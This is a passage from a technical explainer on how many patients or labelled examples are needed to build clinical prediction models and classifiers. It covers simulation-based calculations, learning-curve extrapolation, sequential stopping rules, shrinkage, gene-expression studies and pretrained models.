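| 3 | 25% | 17 | 0.80 | 1,439 | 1,857 |

Across all methods and targets, the estimates for logistic regression ranged from 200 to 6,000 patients in the first case and from 1,000 to 15,000 in the other two. Machine-learning methods needed five to ten times as many patients on average.

Much of this range comes from using different criteria. In the first case, the formula for the average error in predicted risks gives about 220 patients if the target is 5 percentage points. That target is weak for such a rare outcome, and far less strict than requiring a slope above 0.9 with 80% assurance.

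The two packages were supposed to calculate the same quantity, but their results differ. In the second and third cases, the difference is 20% to 30%, which is tolerable given how uncertain the inputs are. In the first case, the results differ almost fourfold, and the samplesizedev figure of 940 looks wrong. In their own paper, Pavlou and colleagues needed about 960 patients to get a median slope of 0.90 with ten predictors, an outcome rate of 10% and a c-statistic of 0.80. The first case has slightly stronger predictors but a rarer outcome, so it should need more patients than that even under the mean criterion. Their variance formula gives a little over 3,000 patients for the assurance criterion, close to the pmsims figure. The samplesizedev figure may come from a mistaken input or a different criterion.

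Smaller differences can arise within a single method. For ten predictors, an outcome rate of 10% and a c-statistic of 0.70, Pavlou and colleagues report a sample size of 2,460 in one place and 2,608 in another, probably because of chance variation between simulations. Details of the software can matter more. The preprint *A general sample size framework* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2025) put the lasso's chance of an acceptable slope with 456 women at 63%. The published version puts it at 75%, although it describes the method in the same way.

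A planner should therefore choose the criterion first and compare only answers to that criterion. If two packages still disagree widely, the team can settle it by simulating 1,000 training sets of the smaller recommended size and counting how many give an acceptable model. Checking one sample size is much quicker than searching for the right one, and it would have quickly revealed the problem with the 940.

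### When the assumed population is wrong

Even a perfect simulation gives the right sample size only for the population that the team assumed, and more repetitions would not reveal a wrong assumption. As with the formulas, the strength of the predictors usually matters most. For the hospital's 20 parameters and 30% complication rate, Pavlou and colleagues' method requires 3,148 patients for an 80% chance of an acceptable slope if the c-statistic is 0.65, 2,002 if it is 0.70, 1,402 if it is 0.75 and 1,080 if it is 0.80. By their approximation, if the team planned for 0.75 but the true value was 0.70, its chance of an acceptable slope would be about 60%. If it planned for 0.70 but the true value was 0.65, the chance would be about 50%.

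One remedy is to choose the reference model at random in each repetition. Riley and colleagues tried this for the lasso in the pre-eclampsia example, with four models whose c-statistics ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. With 456 women, the chance of an acceptable slope hardly changed, at 76% instead of 75%. But this figure is an average over the four models, so good results with strong predictors can hide poor ones with weak predictors. The two strongest models had a combined weight of 40%, and the weakest only 10%. A cautious team would also run the weakest plausible model on its own and check whether the result is acceptable.

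The required sample size also depends on the shape of the relationship between predictors and outcome. When Shamsutdinova and colleagues deliberately used the wrong type of model, such as logistic regression for outcomes generated by boosted trees, some estimates exceeded 20,000 patients. In such cases, there may be no sample large enough.

The distribution of the predictors seems less important, at least for the calibration slope, judging by the heart-valve data. It matters more if the team wants stable predictions for individual patients. Most simulations treat every patient as an independent example. If a few surgeons treated all 2,000 patients and complications depended partly on the surgeon, these simulations would overstate the information in the hospital's data.

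## Extrapolating from pilot data and deciding when to stop

Formulas and simulations both depend on a guess about how strong the predictors are. A team that already has some labelled examples (pilot data) can measure this instead. It trains classifiers on subsets of different sizes, plots their error against the number of training examples, and extends this learning curve to larger training sets. Or it can skip the forecast and keep recruiting until the model is good enough.

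### The inverse power law

Most forecasts assume that a classifier trained on n examples has an average error of

error(n) = a + b × n^(−c).

The constant a is the plateau, the error that would remain with unlimited training data. The other term is the extra error from having only n examples. Its size depends on b, and c determines how quickly it shrinks as n grows. Halving the extra error takes four times as many examples if c is 0.5, and 16 times as many if c is 0.25.

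To fit the curve, a team can take these steps:

1. Draw a random subset of n pilot examples, train a classifier on it from scratch, and measure its error on examples outside the subset.
2. Repeat this with many subsets of the same size and average the errors.
3. Do the same for at least five sizes.
4. Find the values of a, b and c that minimise the squared differences between the formula and the measured errors, allowing none of them to be negative.
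5. Solve the formula for the target error: n = (b/(target − a))^(1/c).

In their review *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) add that the team should tune the classifier's settings separately for each subset, because the best settings can depend strongly on n.

Dakna, Harris and colleagues (2010), in *Addressing the Challenge of Defining Valid Proteomic Biomarkers and Classifiers*, used this method on urine samples. They wanted a problem in which the right answers were beyond doubt, so they predicted a person's sex from protein fragments. Their classifier was a support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin. They trained it on subsets of 67 men and 67 women, tested it on another 134 people, and got

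error(n) = 0.02 + 1.052 × n^(−0.597).

For an error of 10%, n is (1.052/0.08)^(1/0.597), or about 75. For 5% it is about 387, and for 3% about 2,440. No number of examples would bring the error down to 2%. The subsets ranged from 7 to 65 people of each sex, and n appears to count the people in one group. If so, an error of 10% would take about 150 people in total, and 5% about 774.

The curve does not match the paper's other results. With all 67 people per group, it gives an error of 10.5%, but the support vector machine's error is 16.4% in a table of test results. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because both figures come from the same test set and almost the same training data. The two analyses probably used different features or settings.

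### How accurate the forecasts have been

Mukherjee, Tamayo and colleagues (2003), in *Estimating Dataset Size Requirements for Classifying DNA Microarray Data*, introduced the method for microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. To check whether the classifier had learned anything at all, they added a permutation test, which shuffles the class labels many times and counts how often a classifier trained on shuffled labels does as well as the real one. Their datasets had 53 to 280 samples, and their forecasts missed the actual error by 1 to 7 percentage points, according to Figueroa, Zeng-Treitler and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting sample size required for classification performance*. A forecast that misses by 7 points would be useless to a team aiming for an error of 10%.

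Figueroa and colleagues changed the fit to give more weight to results from larger training sets, which are a better guide to how the curve will continue. If the curve has m points, the jth point gets a weight of j/m. They tested this on two sets of sentences from medical records, labelled by whether the patient smoked, and on a set of artificial waveforms. For each dataset, they chose training examples in four ways: one at random and three that picked the examples likely to be most informative. This gave 12 learning curves, to which they fitted 568 power laws using between 80 and 992 examples.

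With random selection, the weights reduced the typical forecast error from 2.0 to 1.2 percentage points for telling smokers from non-smokers, and from 0.6 to 0.5 for telling past from current smokers. They made no difference for the waveforms. The worst forecast for the first task was still wrong by 11 points. Bringing the typical error below one point took 80 to 560 labelled examples, depending on the curve.

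A real pilot study would probably do worse than Figueroa and colleagues, who averaged each point over 100 repetitions, drawing on thousands of labelled sentences, and tested on at least 1,000 more. A team with only 80 labelled sentences can draw many subsets from them, but the subsets overlap, and averaging cannot remove the effect of which 80 sentences the team happened to label.

*scClassify*, a method for identifying cell types, also uses a power law to forecast sample sizes. Its predicted accuracy correlated with the accuracy on further cells at 0.98 and 0.99. These correlations are encouraging, but they don't rule out a constant error, because forecasts that were always 5 points too high would have a correlation of 1.

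More recently, *How Many Samples to Label for an Application Given a Foundation Model?* (Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to four pretrained neural networks, using the task of recognising 21 abnormalities on chest X-rays. The researchers left the networks unchanged and trained only a final linear layer on top of each. They included five normal X-rays for every abnormal one, so 50 abnormal cases meant 300 images. The error in predicting the final c-statistic fell quickly as they fitted the curve to more cases, up to about 50 to 100, then levelled off.

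Predicting the final c-statistic is easier than predicting how many cases a target requires. The curves fitted to at most 50 cases implied that, for 13 of the 20 abnormalities with a result, the best network would need fewer than 100 cases to reach a c-statistic of 0.9. For collapsed lung tissue, the forecast was 67 cases, but the measured c-statistic was only 0.81 with every available case, and the finding is so common that there were almost certainly far more than 67. For a network pretrained on everyday photographs, the forecast was more than a million cases, or no number at all, for 16 of the 21 abnormalities. The fit also forced the plateau to lie between 0.8 and 1, so the fitted curve had to keep rising even where the real one might have levelled off at 0.7.

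Kruzel and Klein (2026), in *Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, studied motion sensors that recognise what people are doing or where they carry their phone. They found that a logarithmic curve, a × log(n) + b, fitted accuracy better than a power law did. They measured accuracy at ten training sizes on six datasets, then compared curves fitted to the first few points with a curve fitted to nearly all the points. In the tasks with more than two classes, the early fits for four datasets came within 5% of the fuller curve after about four points. The other two datasets needed seven points, and their two-point fits were off by 30% and 43%.

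These comparisons show how soon the fitted curve stops changing, not how well it predicts new measurements. The curves have to agree in the end because they are fitted to the same points. A logarithm also has no plateau, and on one dataset the fit to the first three points implies an accuracy of 139% at the largest training size. The datasets had only 9 to 52 people each, and the researchers split short stretches of recording, rather than people, between training and test sets. Their curves therefore describe the benefit of more recording from the same people. To estimate how many people to recruit, a team has to add whole people at each step.

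### Why the plateau is hard to find

Early points on a learning curve give little information about where it will level off. The table shows four curves for the urine study that pass through the same errors at 7 and 65 people per group. One is the published curve, which has a plateau of 2%, and the other three stay within one percentage point of it between those sizes.

| Plateau (a) | b | c | n for 10% error | n for 5% error |
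| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.981 | 0.531 | 74 | 273 |
| 2% | 1.052 | 0.597 | 75 | 387 |
| 4% | 1.175 | 0.686 | 76 | 1,041 |
| 5% | 1.272 | 0.744 | 78 | never |

The four curves give similar estimates for the 10% target because it lies just beyond the data. Their estimates for the 5% target differ widely, and the pilot data provide little basis for choosing among them. With 134 people in the test set, an error of 5% has a standard error of 1.9 points. Because every classifier is tested on the same people, a chance excess of easy cases lowers the whole curve and makes the fitted plateau too low, even if the curve looks smooth.

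If the test cases come from the pilot data themselves, noise can hide the learning curve completely, as it did in the cell experiments of Beleites and colleagues. In the study by Dakna and colleagues, the classifier's accuracy on the separate test set rose from 55% to 84% as the groups grew. They also tried leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests on one person at a time and trains on the rest. This gave an accuracy of 100% with 7 people per group, 95% with 20, 84% with 33 and 94% with 67, so someone who plotted only these figures would conclude that more data made the classifier worse.

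A flat curve is also ambiguous. *Effect of training-sample size and classification difficulty on the accuracy* describes three predictions from gene activity in breast cancer. Performance levelled off at 80 to 100 patients for the easiest prediction, whether the tumour had oestrogen receptors. It was still rising at 220 patients for response to chemotherapy. For response among patients whose tumours lacked the receptors, it barely moved between 25 and 85 patients, which could mean that the genes carry little information about response or that 85 patients are too few to find it.

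The power law can extrapolate poorly even without noise, because the real curve may have a different shape. In the two-class model used earlier to explain overfitting, with 100 features and δ = 2, the error is 34% with 20 training examples and 24% with 100. A power law fitted to the exact errors in that range has a plateau of zero and predicts an error below 15% with 1,000 examples and about 9% with 10,000. The model's actual errors are 17% and 16%, and no rule can get below 15.9%.

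Viering and Loog list 14 formulas that researchers have fitted to learning curves and conclude that none is right in general. The power law with a plateau often fits and extrapolates well. But in one study of decision trees on 121 datasets, an exponential curve fitted best in 64 cases and the power law in only 13. That study tested only how well the formulas fitted points already measured, not how well they extrapolated. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, offers a reason why the best formula varies. In his model, a learner masters situations as it meets them. The error falls exponentially if all situations are equally common, and can fall as a power law if many are rare. A team seldom knows in advance which case applies, so it should fit several formulas and distrust any forecast on which they disagree.

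### Curves that misbehave

Every one of these formulas assumes that more data helps. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, a database of learning curves, checked how often this is true. They trained standard classifiers on 72 carefully chosen public datasets, 25 times at each training size. About 14% of the curves misbehaved, meaning that the error rose significantly somewhere or the gains did not steadily diminish. The error rose on 11% of the curves. The rate depended heavily on the type of classifier:

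| Classifier | Misbehaving curves |
| --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 1.5% |
| Random forest | 3.0% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Support vector machine (radial kernel) | 15.8% |
| Neural network | 27.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
| Support vector machine (sigmoid kernel) | 58.1% |

The statistical test allows up to 5% false alarms, so the rates for trees and logistic regression could be due to chance. Yan and colleagues used default settings, and tuning might remove some of the problems. Standardising the features removed most of the neural networks' problems but made little difference to most other classifiers. When the researchers fitted power laws, the typical squared error was more than ten times larger on curves that rose at some point than on curves that didn't.

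On some learning curves, error rises to a peak and then falls as examples are added. With linear discriminant analysis, a version of Fisher's discriminant, the peak comes when the number of examples is about equal to the number of features, for the same reason that error peaks as features are added. If a pilot study stopped just before the peak, its results would suggest that recruiting more patients makes the classifier worse.

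Other curves, 7% of the total, dip, meaning the error falls, then rises and never recovers. This can happen when the classifier has the wrong form for the problem and training optimises something other than the error rate. Logistic regression, for example, is fitted to give the best probabilities. If no linear rule describes the classes well, the best-fitting probabilities can lead to more mistakes than a rule that a small sample happens to produce.

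A learning curve can also drop suddenly. Viering and Loog constructed a problem with 100 features, 99 of which are noise. The other equals the label divided by 100. With fewer than 100 examples, their classifier fits the data with small weights on the noise. At 100 examples, it has to use the informative feature, and the error falls abruptly. The results of a pilot study with 80 examples would not show that this drop was coming.

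### Recruiting until the model is good enough

A team can refit its model as patients arrive and stop when the model meets a target, instead of forecasting the sample size it needs. Christodoulou, van Smeden and colleagues proposed this for medical models in *Adaptive sample size determination for the development of clinical prediction models* (2021). They illustrated it with 4,888 patients examined for coronary artery disease, starting with 100 and adding more in random order.

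Legha, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential sample size calculations and learning curves safeguard the robust development*, extended the method to individual patients' predictions. After every 100 patients, they refitted the model and also fitted it to 200 bootstrap samples, each the same size as the original sample and drawn with replacement from the recruited patients. The differences between the 200 models show how optimistic the apparent performance is and how much each patient's predicted risk could vary.

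Their example was acute kidney injury in intensive care, which affected 17.3% of 20,413 patients. The model had six predictors. An earlier study suggested a c-statistic of 0.78, for which the standard formula gives 342 patients. These are the numbers of patients at which an ordinary logistic regression met various stopping rules:

| Stopping rule | Patients |
| --- | --- |
| Average chance of putting a patient on the wrong side of a 10% risk threshold is at most 10% | 800 |
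| Optimism in the c-statistic is at most 0.02 | 900 |
| Corrected calibration slope is at least 0.9 | 1,100 |
| 95% range of a patient's predicted risk is at most 10 points wide on average | 1,500 |
| Furthest end of that range is at most 5 points from the prediction on average | 1,800 |

With 300 patients, close to the planned number, the corrected slope was only 0.78. The plan failed because the c-statistic turned out to be 0.67. With that value, the formula gives 994 patients, close to the 1,100 that the rule required. Sequential recruitment can also reduce the number of patients needed. If Legha and colleagues had assumed a c-statistic of 0.60, the formula would have given 2,931 patients.

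Stable predictions for individuals required far more patients than a good average slope, and shrinkage reduced the number only slightly, to between 1,500 and 1,800 depending on the method. The limits are a matter of judgement. A range 10 percentage points wide is broad when the average risk is 17%. Legha and colleagues recommend that researchers agree the limits with patients and doctors beforehand.

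They also recommend starting with at least enough patients to estimate the overall risk, which is 323 for the hospital. The hospital should also set a maximum in case the rule is never met. A cautious choice would be 3,148, the number of patients it would need if the c-statistic were 0.65. The method suits complications that appear within days. If the outcome takes a year to appear, the team must either pause recruitment before each check or recruit many patients it may not need.

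### Stopping on a lucky estimate

A team that checks repeatedly and stops at the first good result is more likely to stop when the model looks better than it is by chance. The size of this effect can be estimated from the approximation behind the shrinkage formula, slope ≈ 1 − p/LR, where p is the number of parameters and LR measures how much the predictors improve the fit. With six parameters, the estimated slope reaches 0.9 when LR reaches 60. In the kidney example, LR should average about 49 with 800 patients, which corresponds to a slope of 0.88. But the variance of LR is roughly four times its average, minus 2p, so its standard deviation is about 14. About one study in five would therefore already reach an estimated slope of 0.9 at 800 patients.

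In these studies, the predictors look stronger than they are, so the models are worse than average. When the estimated slope has just reached 0.9 at 800 patients, the same approximation puts the true slope at about 0.8. Bootstrap estimates have the same problem because they treat the recruited patients as if they were the whole population.

To guard against random variation, Legha and colleagues required each stopping rule to be met at two checks in a row. Requiring three or five did not change their answers. This gives limited reassurance, because they followed only one random order of recruitment. The check at 900 patients also includes all 800 patients from the previous check, so a lucky result at 800 is likely to persist at 900.

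Fixing the stopping rule in advance prevents a team from choosing a convenient moment to finish, but does not remove this bias. The team can measure the bias beforehand by running the whole procedure on many simulated studies and counting how often it stops with a poor model. If that happens too often, the team can raise the minimum number of patients or require a slope of, say, 0.92.

A separate test set gives further protection. *External validation of machine learning models* proposes stopping model building when the learning curve predicts too little gain from more data, and keeping the remaining patients for validation. Their data don't affect the decision to stop, so testing on them can reveal whether the model had done well only by luck.

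## Matching the classifier and its features to the sample

A team that can't recruit more patients can still choose a classifier that needs fewer or use more informative features. Algorithms differ greatly in how much data they need, but comparisons between them are easy to misread.

### How much data each algorithm needs

*Modern modelling techniques are data hungry* (van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg, 2014), an early comparison, used records of patients with head and neck cancer, traumatic brain injury and minor head injury. The researchers copied each group 6 to 20 times to make a large artificial cohort and fitted five kinds of model to it. They used each fitted model to generate new outcomes, so that every method had one set of outcomes that suited it. They then trained all five methods on samples of increasing size from one half of the cohort and tested them on the other half.

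The c-statistic of logistic regression levelled off at about 20 to 50 events per variable. Support vector machines, neural networks and random forests often still had optimism above 0.01 with more than 200 events per variable. With the hospital's 20 predictors, 20 to 50 events per variable requires about 1,300 to 3,300 patients, and 200 requires more than 13,000.

The optimism criterion is misleading for random forests. A forest of fully grown trees ranks its training cases almost perfectly, so its optimism is large even if it predicts new cases well. In this study, the forests did about as well on new patients as logistic regression. Some of the simulated problems were also unrealistic. When a forest generated the outcomes for the brain injury patients, another forest predicted them with a c-statistic of 0.988, probably because the original forest had memorised individual patients.

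Silvey and Liu (2024), in *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data*, used 16 much larger datasets, with 70,000 to a million patients each, though eight of these were artificial datasets generated from smaller real ones. For each algorithm, they fitted a learning curve and found the sample size at which the c-statistic came within 0.02 of its value on the full dataset:

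| Algorithm | Median size | Range | Average events per feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 696 | 204 to about 6,800 | 11 |
| Random forest | 3,404 | 250 to 140,499 | 231 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 9,960 | 960 to 65,556 | 205 |
| Neural network | 12,298 | 1,824 to 180,835 | 342 |

These sizes show when more data stops helping each algorithm much, not which algorithm is best at a given size. Each algorithm had to approach its own best result, and with all the data boosted trees beat logistic regression by 0.028 on average. On a breast tumour dataset, logistic regression needed 558 patients to reach its target c-statistic of 0.66. Boosted trees needed 19,668 to reach their target of 0.76, but very probably passed 0.66 with far fewer.

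The ranges are wide because the datasets differed in difficulty. Each extra percentage point in the rarer class's share reduced the required sample size by 4% to 7%, partly because the same number of patients then included more events. Each extra feature increased the required size by about 6% for logistic regression. For the other algorithms, the size depended most on how far the data departed from a simple linear pattern. Silvey and Liu measured this by how much boosted trees outperformed logistic regression on the full dataset. Where the gap was at least 0.05, boosted trees needed about four times as many patients as on the other datasets, neural networks seven times and random forests 16 times.

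Silvey and Liu also fitted equations that predict the required size from such properties. For the hospital's 30% complication rate, 20 features and a c-statistic of 0.70, the equations give about 830 patients for logistic regression (if 70% of the features are useful), 4,300 for a random forest and 11,800 for boosted trees. These figures are rough because each equation is based on 16 datasets and default settings. The 830 is also less than half of the 2,000 patients the hospital needs for a good calibration slope, because a model can rank patients well before its predicted risks are reliable.

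### When the model has the wrong form

The advantage of flexible methods is that they can fit patterns that a simple regression misses. Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques*, tested how much data it takes for this to pay off. They used records of 217,216 patients admitted with acute heart problems, 6.3% of whom died in hospital, and generated outcomes from known models so that they knew each patient's true risk. For ten predictors and an average error of 2 percentage points in the predicted risks, the standard formula gives 1,182 patients. This table shows the errors, in percentage points, at that size and at two larger ones:

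| Source of outcomes | Model fitted | 1,182 patients | 4,225 patients | 15,105 patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | Logistic regression | 1.56 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression | Boosted trees | 2.81 | 2.06 | 1.76 |
| Boosted trees | Logistic regression | 2.38 | 1.93 | 1.79 |
| Boosted trees | Boosted trees | 2.37 | 1.49 | 1.01 |
| Regression with all pairwise interactions | Logistic regression | 2.83 | 2.46 | 2.35 |
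| Regression with all pairwise interactions | Boosted trees | 3.06 | 2.46 | 2.15 |

When logistic regression had the right form, using 13 times as many patients cut its error by almost three quarters, about what the square-root law predicts. When it lacked the interactions, the same increase cut its error by only a sixth. But it still beat boosted trees at 1,182 patients, and the trees matched it only at 4,225. In a small sample, a model can therefore be the better choice even if the team knows it is too simple. Neither method got the error down to 2 points in the interaction problem, although the paper's abstract says both reached the target.

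Random forests did badly throughout. When logistic regression generated the outcomes, their error fell only from 3.6 to 3.3 points. Part of the reason is that the software used the share of fully grown trees that predicted death as a patient's risk. Since few patients died, no tree predicted death for most patients, and their predicted risk was exactly zero. A team that wants probabilities from a forest should stop the trees from growing fully, so that each final group contains enough patients to estimate a risk.

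Trees also have trouble with smooth effects, because they divide patients at cut-offs. In a simulation study, *Plug and play use of tree based methods* found that tree-based models learned effects that rose and fell in steps, even from large datasets. If the hospital used such a model, a patient's predicted risk could jump on their birthday.

The team can often get the right form by adding a few terms to a regression. In a second experiment on heart failure patients, Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues generated outcomes from a regression in which continuous predictors had curved effects. With 2,922 training patients, the error was 4.3 points for a regression with only straight-line effects, 3.6 for boosted trees and 2.8 for a regression with curves. With 10,448 patients, the errors were 4.0, 3.3 and 1.5. The regression with curves had an advantage because it exactly matched the model that generated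 the outcomes, but doctors often know which effects are likely to be curved.

For boosted trees, Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues suggest using the sample size formula for a regression that includes the curves and interactions the trees might find. Adding the 190 pairwise interactions between the hospital's 20 predictors gives 210 parameters. At an R² of 0.1, this raises the sample size from the shrinkage formula from 1,698 patients to about 17,800. That is the same order of magnitude as the result from Silvey and Liu's equation, and far more patients than the hospital is likely to recruit.

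### What shrinkage does to the coefficients

With a few hundred patients, even a 20-parameter regression overfits, and shrinkage is the usual remedy. Ordinary logistic regression chooses the coefficients that fit the training set best. Ridge regression and the lasso subtract a penalty from the measure of fit. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients in ridge regression and to the sum of their absolute values in the lasso. Both methods therefore produce smaller coefficients that fit the training set slightly less well.

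Suppose the hospital has 300 patients, and its predictors are uncorrelated and standardised, so that each coefficient is the change in log-odds per standard deviation. Ten predictors have a true coefficient of 0.23, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.1, and the other ten are useless. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.13, so a useless predictor can easily look as strong as a useful one. Ridge regression multiplies every coefficient by roughly the same factor, and the best factor here is about 0.6. The lasso instead moves every coefficient towards zero by about the same amount, and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that. With four invented estimates and a lasso step of 0.10, the results are:

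| Predictor | No shrinkage | Ridge | Lasso |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Blood pressure | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Haemoglobin | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Height | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 |

Shrinkage also makes the predicted risks less extreme. If a patient's measurements put the log-odds 2 above average, the model predicts a risk of 76% without shrinkage and 59% with a ridge factor of 0.6. When predictors are correlated, ridge regression tends to spread the weight among them, while the lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, and a slightly different sample can change which one it keeps.

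Some simulations suggest that shrinkage can let a model work with much less data. A review by Shamsutdinova and colleagues cites findings that five events per variable can be enough if the predictors are only weakly correlated and the model uses a penalty. But researchers must estimate the right amount of shrinkage from the same small dataset, usually by cross-validation.

Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues tested shrinkage methods in simulations for *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance* (2020). Shrinkage improved the calibration slope on average but often made it vary more from one training set to another. For most methods, the estimated amount of shrinkage was negatively correlated with the amount needed, so the models that had overfitted most tended to get the least correction.

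This happens because a model that fits well by chance seems to need little shrinkage. The table below uses the approximation behind the shrinkage formula to show what a chance error of one standard error in the predictors' combined strength does to the hospital's model:

| Patients | How the predictors look | Estimated factor | Factor needed | Slope after shrinkage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
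| 300 | Too strong | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| 300 | Too weak | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 2,000 | Too strong | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 2,000 | Too weak | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.08 |

The estimated shrinkage factor is poor with 300 patients, when the model needs a lot of shrinkage, and reasonably accurate with 2,000, when it needs little.

Shrinkage is still worth using, because without it the 300-patient models would have slopes of about 0.6, but it doesn't make 300 patients enough for 20 parameters. Dropping weak predictors before looking at the outcomes is more dependable, because it removes chance errors without requiring the team to estimate anything.

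### Planning with thousands of features

A study of gene activity may measure 10,000 genes in 60 patients, which is far too many genes for any rule based on events per parameter. The study can still succeed if a few genes differ clearly between the classes and the team can find them. Dobbin and Simon (2006) based a planning method on this idea in *Sample size planning for developing classifiers using high dimensional DNA microarray data*. The method finds the sample size at which a classifier's average accuracy comes within a chosen tolerance, such as 5 percentage points, of that of the best possible linear classifier.

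The main input is the effect size, e, which is the difference between a gene's average activity in the two classes divided by its standard deviation within a class. The planner also supplies the number of genes, g, the tolerance and the share of patients in each class. The method assumes a very simple classifier, which tests each gene separately, keeps those that differ at significance level α, and gives them equal weight. If m genes are informative and each has a probability P of passing the test, then for independent genes and equal classes

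accuracy ≈ Φ((e/2) × mP/√(mP + (g − m)α)).

The classifier keeps an average of mP informative genes and (g − m)α others that add only noise. If the informative genes were known perfectly, the accuracy would be Φ((e/2)√m).

Selecting the genes is the step that needs the data. For example, with 10,000 genes, ten of them informative with an effect size of 1.5, and a significance level of 0.001, about ten useless genes will pass the test by chance. With about 42 patients, P is 0.9 and the accuracy is about 94%, compared with a maximum of 99%. With about 25 patients, P is 0.5 and the accuracy is 83%.

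A planner seldom knows m, so the method uses the value of m that gives the largest shortfall, usually a single informative gene. It also tries many values of α at each sample size, keeps the best, and adds patients until the shortfall is within the tolerance. For an effect size of 1.5 and a tolerance of 5 points, this requires about 60 patients. Dobbin and Simon conclude that 20 to 30 patients per class may be enough in many cases.

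A classifier can be within the tolerance and still have low accuracy, because the tolerance is measured from the best possible accuracy. With a single informative gene and an effect size of 1.5, the best possible accuracy is only 77%, so training on the 60 patients guarantees an average of just 72%. As with other methods that target an average, a classifier built from a single training set can do much worse. In one of Dobbin and Simon's simulations, the average accuracy was 92% but the worst classifier's was 79%.

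If the classes are unequal in size, Dobbin and Simon suggest dividing the sample size by twice the share of the smaller class. At the hospital's 30% complication rate, 60 patients would become 100. Kohl's function for the statistical software R uses this adjustment and gives larger sample sizes for unequal classes than the original online calculator.

When every informative gene has a tiny effect size of 0.2, the method puts the best possible accuracy at 76% with 50 such genes. With 200, the limit rises to 92%, but finding enough of them takes 500 patients or more. *Sample size and statistical power considerations in high-dimensionality data settings* checks the method against simulations with weak effects. With 150 samples, 1% of features informative and an effect size of 0.34, the method predicted an accuracy of 60%, and four common classifiers averaged 58% to 64%.

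In practice, the difficulty of the task can matter more than the choice of classifier. *Effect of training-sample size and classification difficulty on the accuracy*, the breast cancer study whose learning curves appeared earlier, tried 40 combinations of feature selection and classifier on each of three tasks:

| Task | Clearly informative gene measurements | c-statistics on separate patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
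| Oestrogen receptor status | 1,502 | 0.88–0.94 |
| Response to chemotherapy | 252 | 0.61–0.80 |
| Response among receptor-negative patients | 5 | 0.34–0.62 |

The best combination for each harder task did about as well as the worst combination for the next easier task, or worse. Simple linear methods were consistently among the best. The differences within each task are hard to interpret because the confidence intervals overlapped widely, especially in the third task, which had only 50 training and 40 test patients.

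### Why lists of selected features are unstable

Researchers often want to know which genes matter as well as predict an outcome, and identifying those genes takes far more data than prediction does. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues, in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* (2005), reanalysed a single well-known dataset and found that it could have produced many different gene lists that predicted equally well. The list depended strongly on which patients were used to select the genes.

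This happens because many genes are about equally correlated with the outcome. With 100 patients, an estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.1. If several hundred genes have true correlations between 0.2 and 0.3, chance largely determines which of them reach the top of the list. Many of these genes are also correlated with each other, so a classifier can replace one with another and lose little accuracy.

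In a follow-up study, *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list* (2006), Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany calculated that two breast cancer studies would typically each need several thousand patients to share half of their selected genes.

Kim, in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy* (2009), tested this on 1,372 breast cancer samples pooled from eight studies. Kim repeatedly drew random groups of patients, listed the 100 genes most strongly related to survival in each group, and compared the lists. Separately, Kim trained classifiers on groups of different sizes and compared their predictions for the same 100 patients:

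| Patients per group | Average overlap of gene lists | Agreement of predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.3% | 83% |
| 200 | – | 91% |
| 300 | – | 95% |
| 500 | – | 97% |
| 600 | 16.6% | – |

Two classifiers can therefore classify nearly every patient the same way while using mostly different genes. Any two of Kim's groups of 600 shared about 44% of their patients, so the genes selected in independent studies would overlap even less.

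A few hundred training patients were enough for classifiers to make consistent predictions, but they often agreed on the wrong answer. Even with 500 training patients, Kim's best method got 35% of new patients wrong on average. If a small study reports a list of 50 selected genes, the list is best read as one of many possible lists, even if the classifier works well.

### Borrowing information from pretrained models

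A pretrained model can also help when labels are scarce. It has already learned from a large amount of other data to turn an image or text into a list of numbers that describe its content. The team can leave the model unchanged, use these numbers as features, and train only a simple classifier on them.

In the two-class model used earlier to explain overfitting, a classifier trained on 50 labelled examples with 1,000 features has a true accuracy of 59% if the class centres are 2 standard deviations apart. If pretrained features double that distance to 4, the true accuracy rises to 79%. Reaching 79% at the original distance would take about 1,900 examples. The benefit depends on whether the pretraining data resemble the task. In the chest X-ray study of Nechaev and colleagues, a network pretrained on everyday photographs was a poor substitute for one suited to medical images.

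Tables such as the hospital's are harder to pretrain on, because every table has different columns. TabPFN, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues described in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), gets round this by learning from about 130 million artificial datasets. It takes a labelled training set together with the new cases, and makes a prediction for each new case without adjusting its weights to the new dataset. In effect, pretraining on the artificial datasets makes it favour patterns that are plausible in a small table, much as a penalty makes a regression favour small coefficients.

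The 2025 version of TabPFN handles up to 10,000 rows and 500 features. On 29 classification datasets, its score with default settings averaged 0.94, compared with 0.75 for CatBoost, a popular form of boosted trees. These scores are c-statistics rescaled so that the best method on each dataset gets 1 and the worst gets 0, so the actual differences were much smaller. With half of the training data, TabPFN did about as well as CatBoost with all of it. These results make it a strong candidate for small tables, but they give little evidence about the calibration slope of a model trained on 300 patients. The hospital should compare it with a penalised logistic regression on the same patients.

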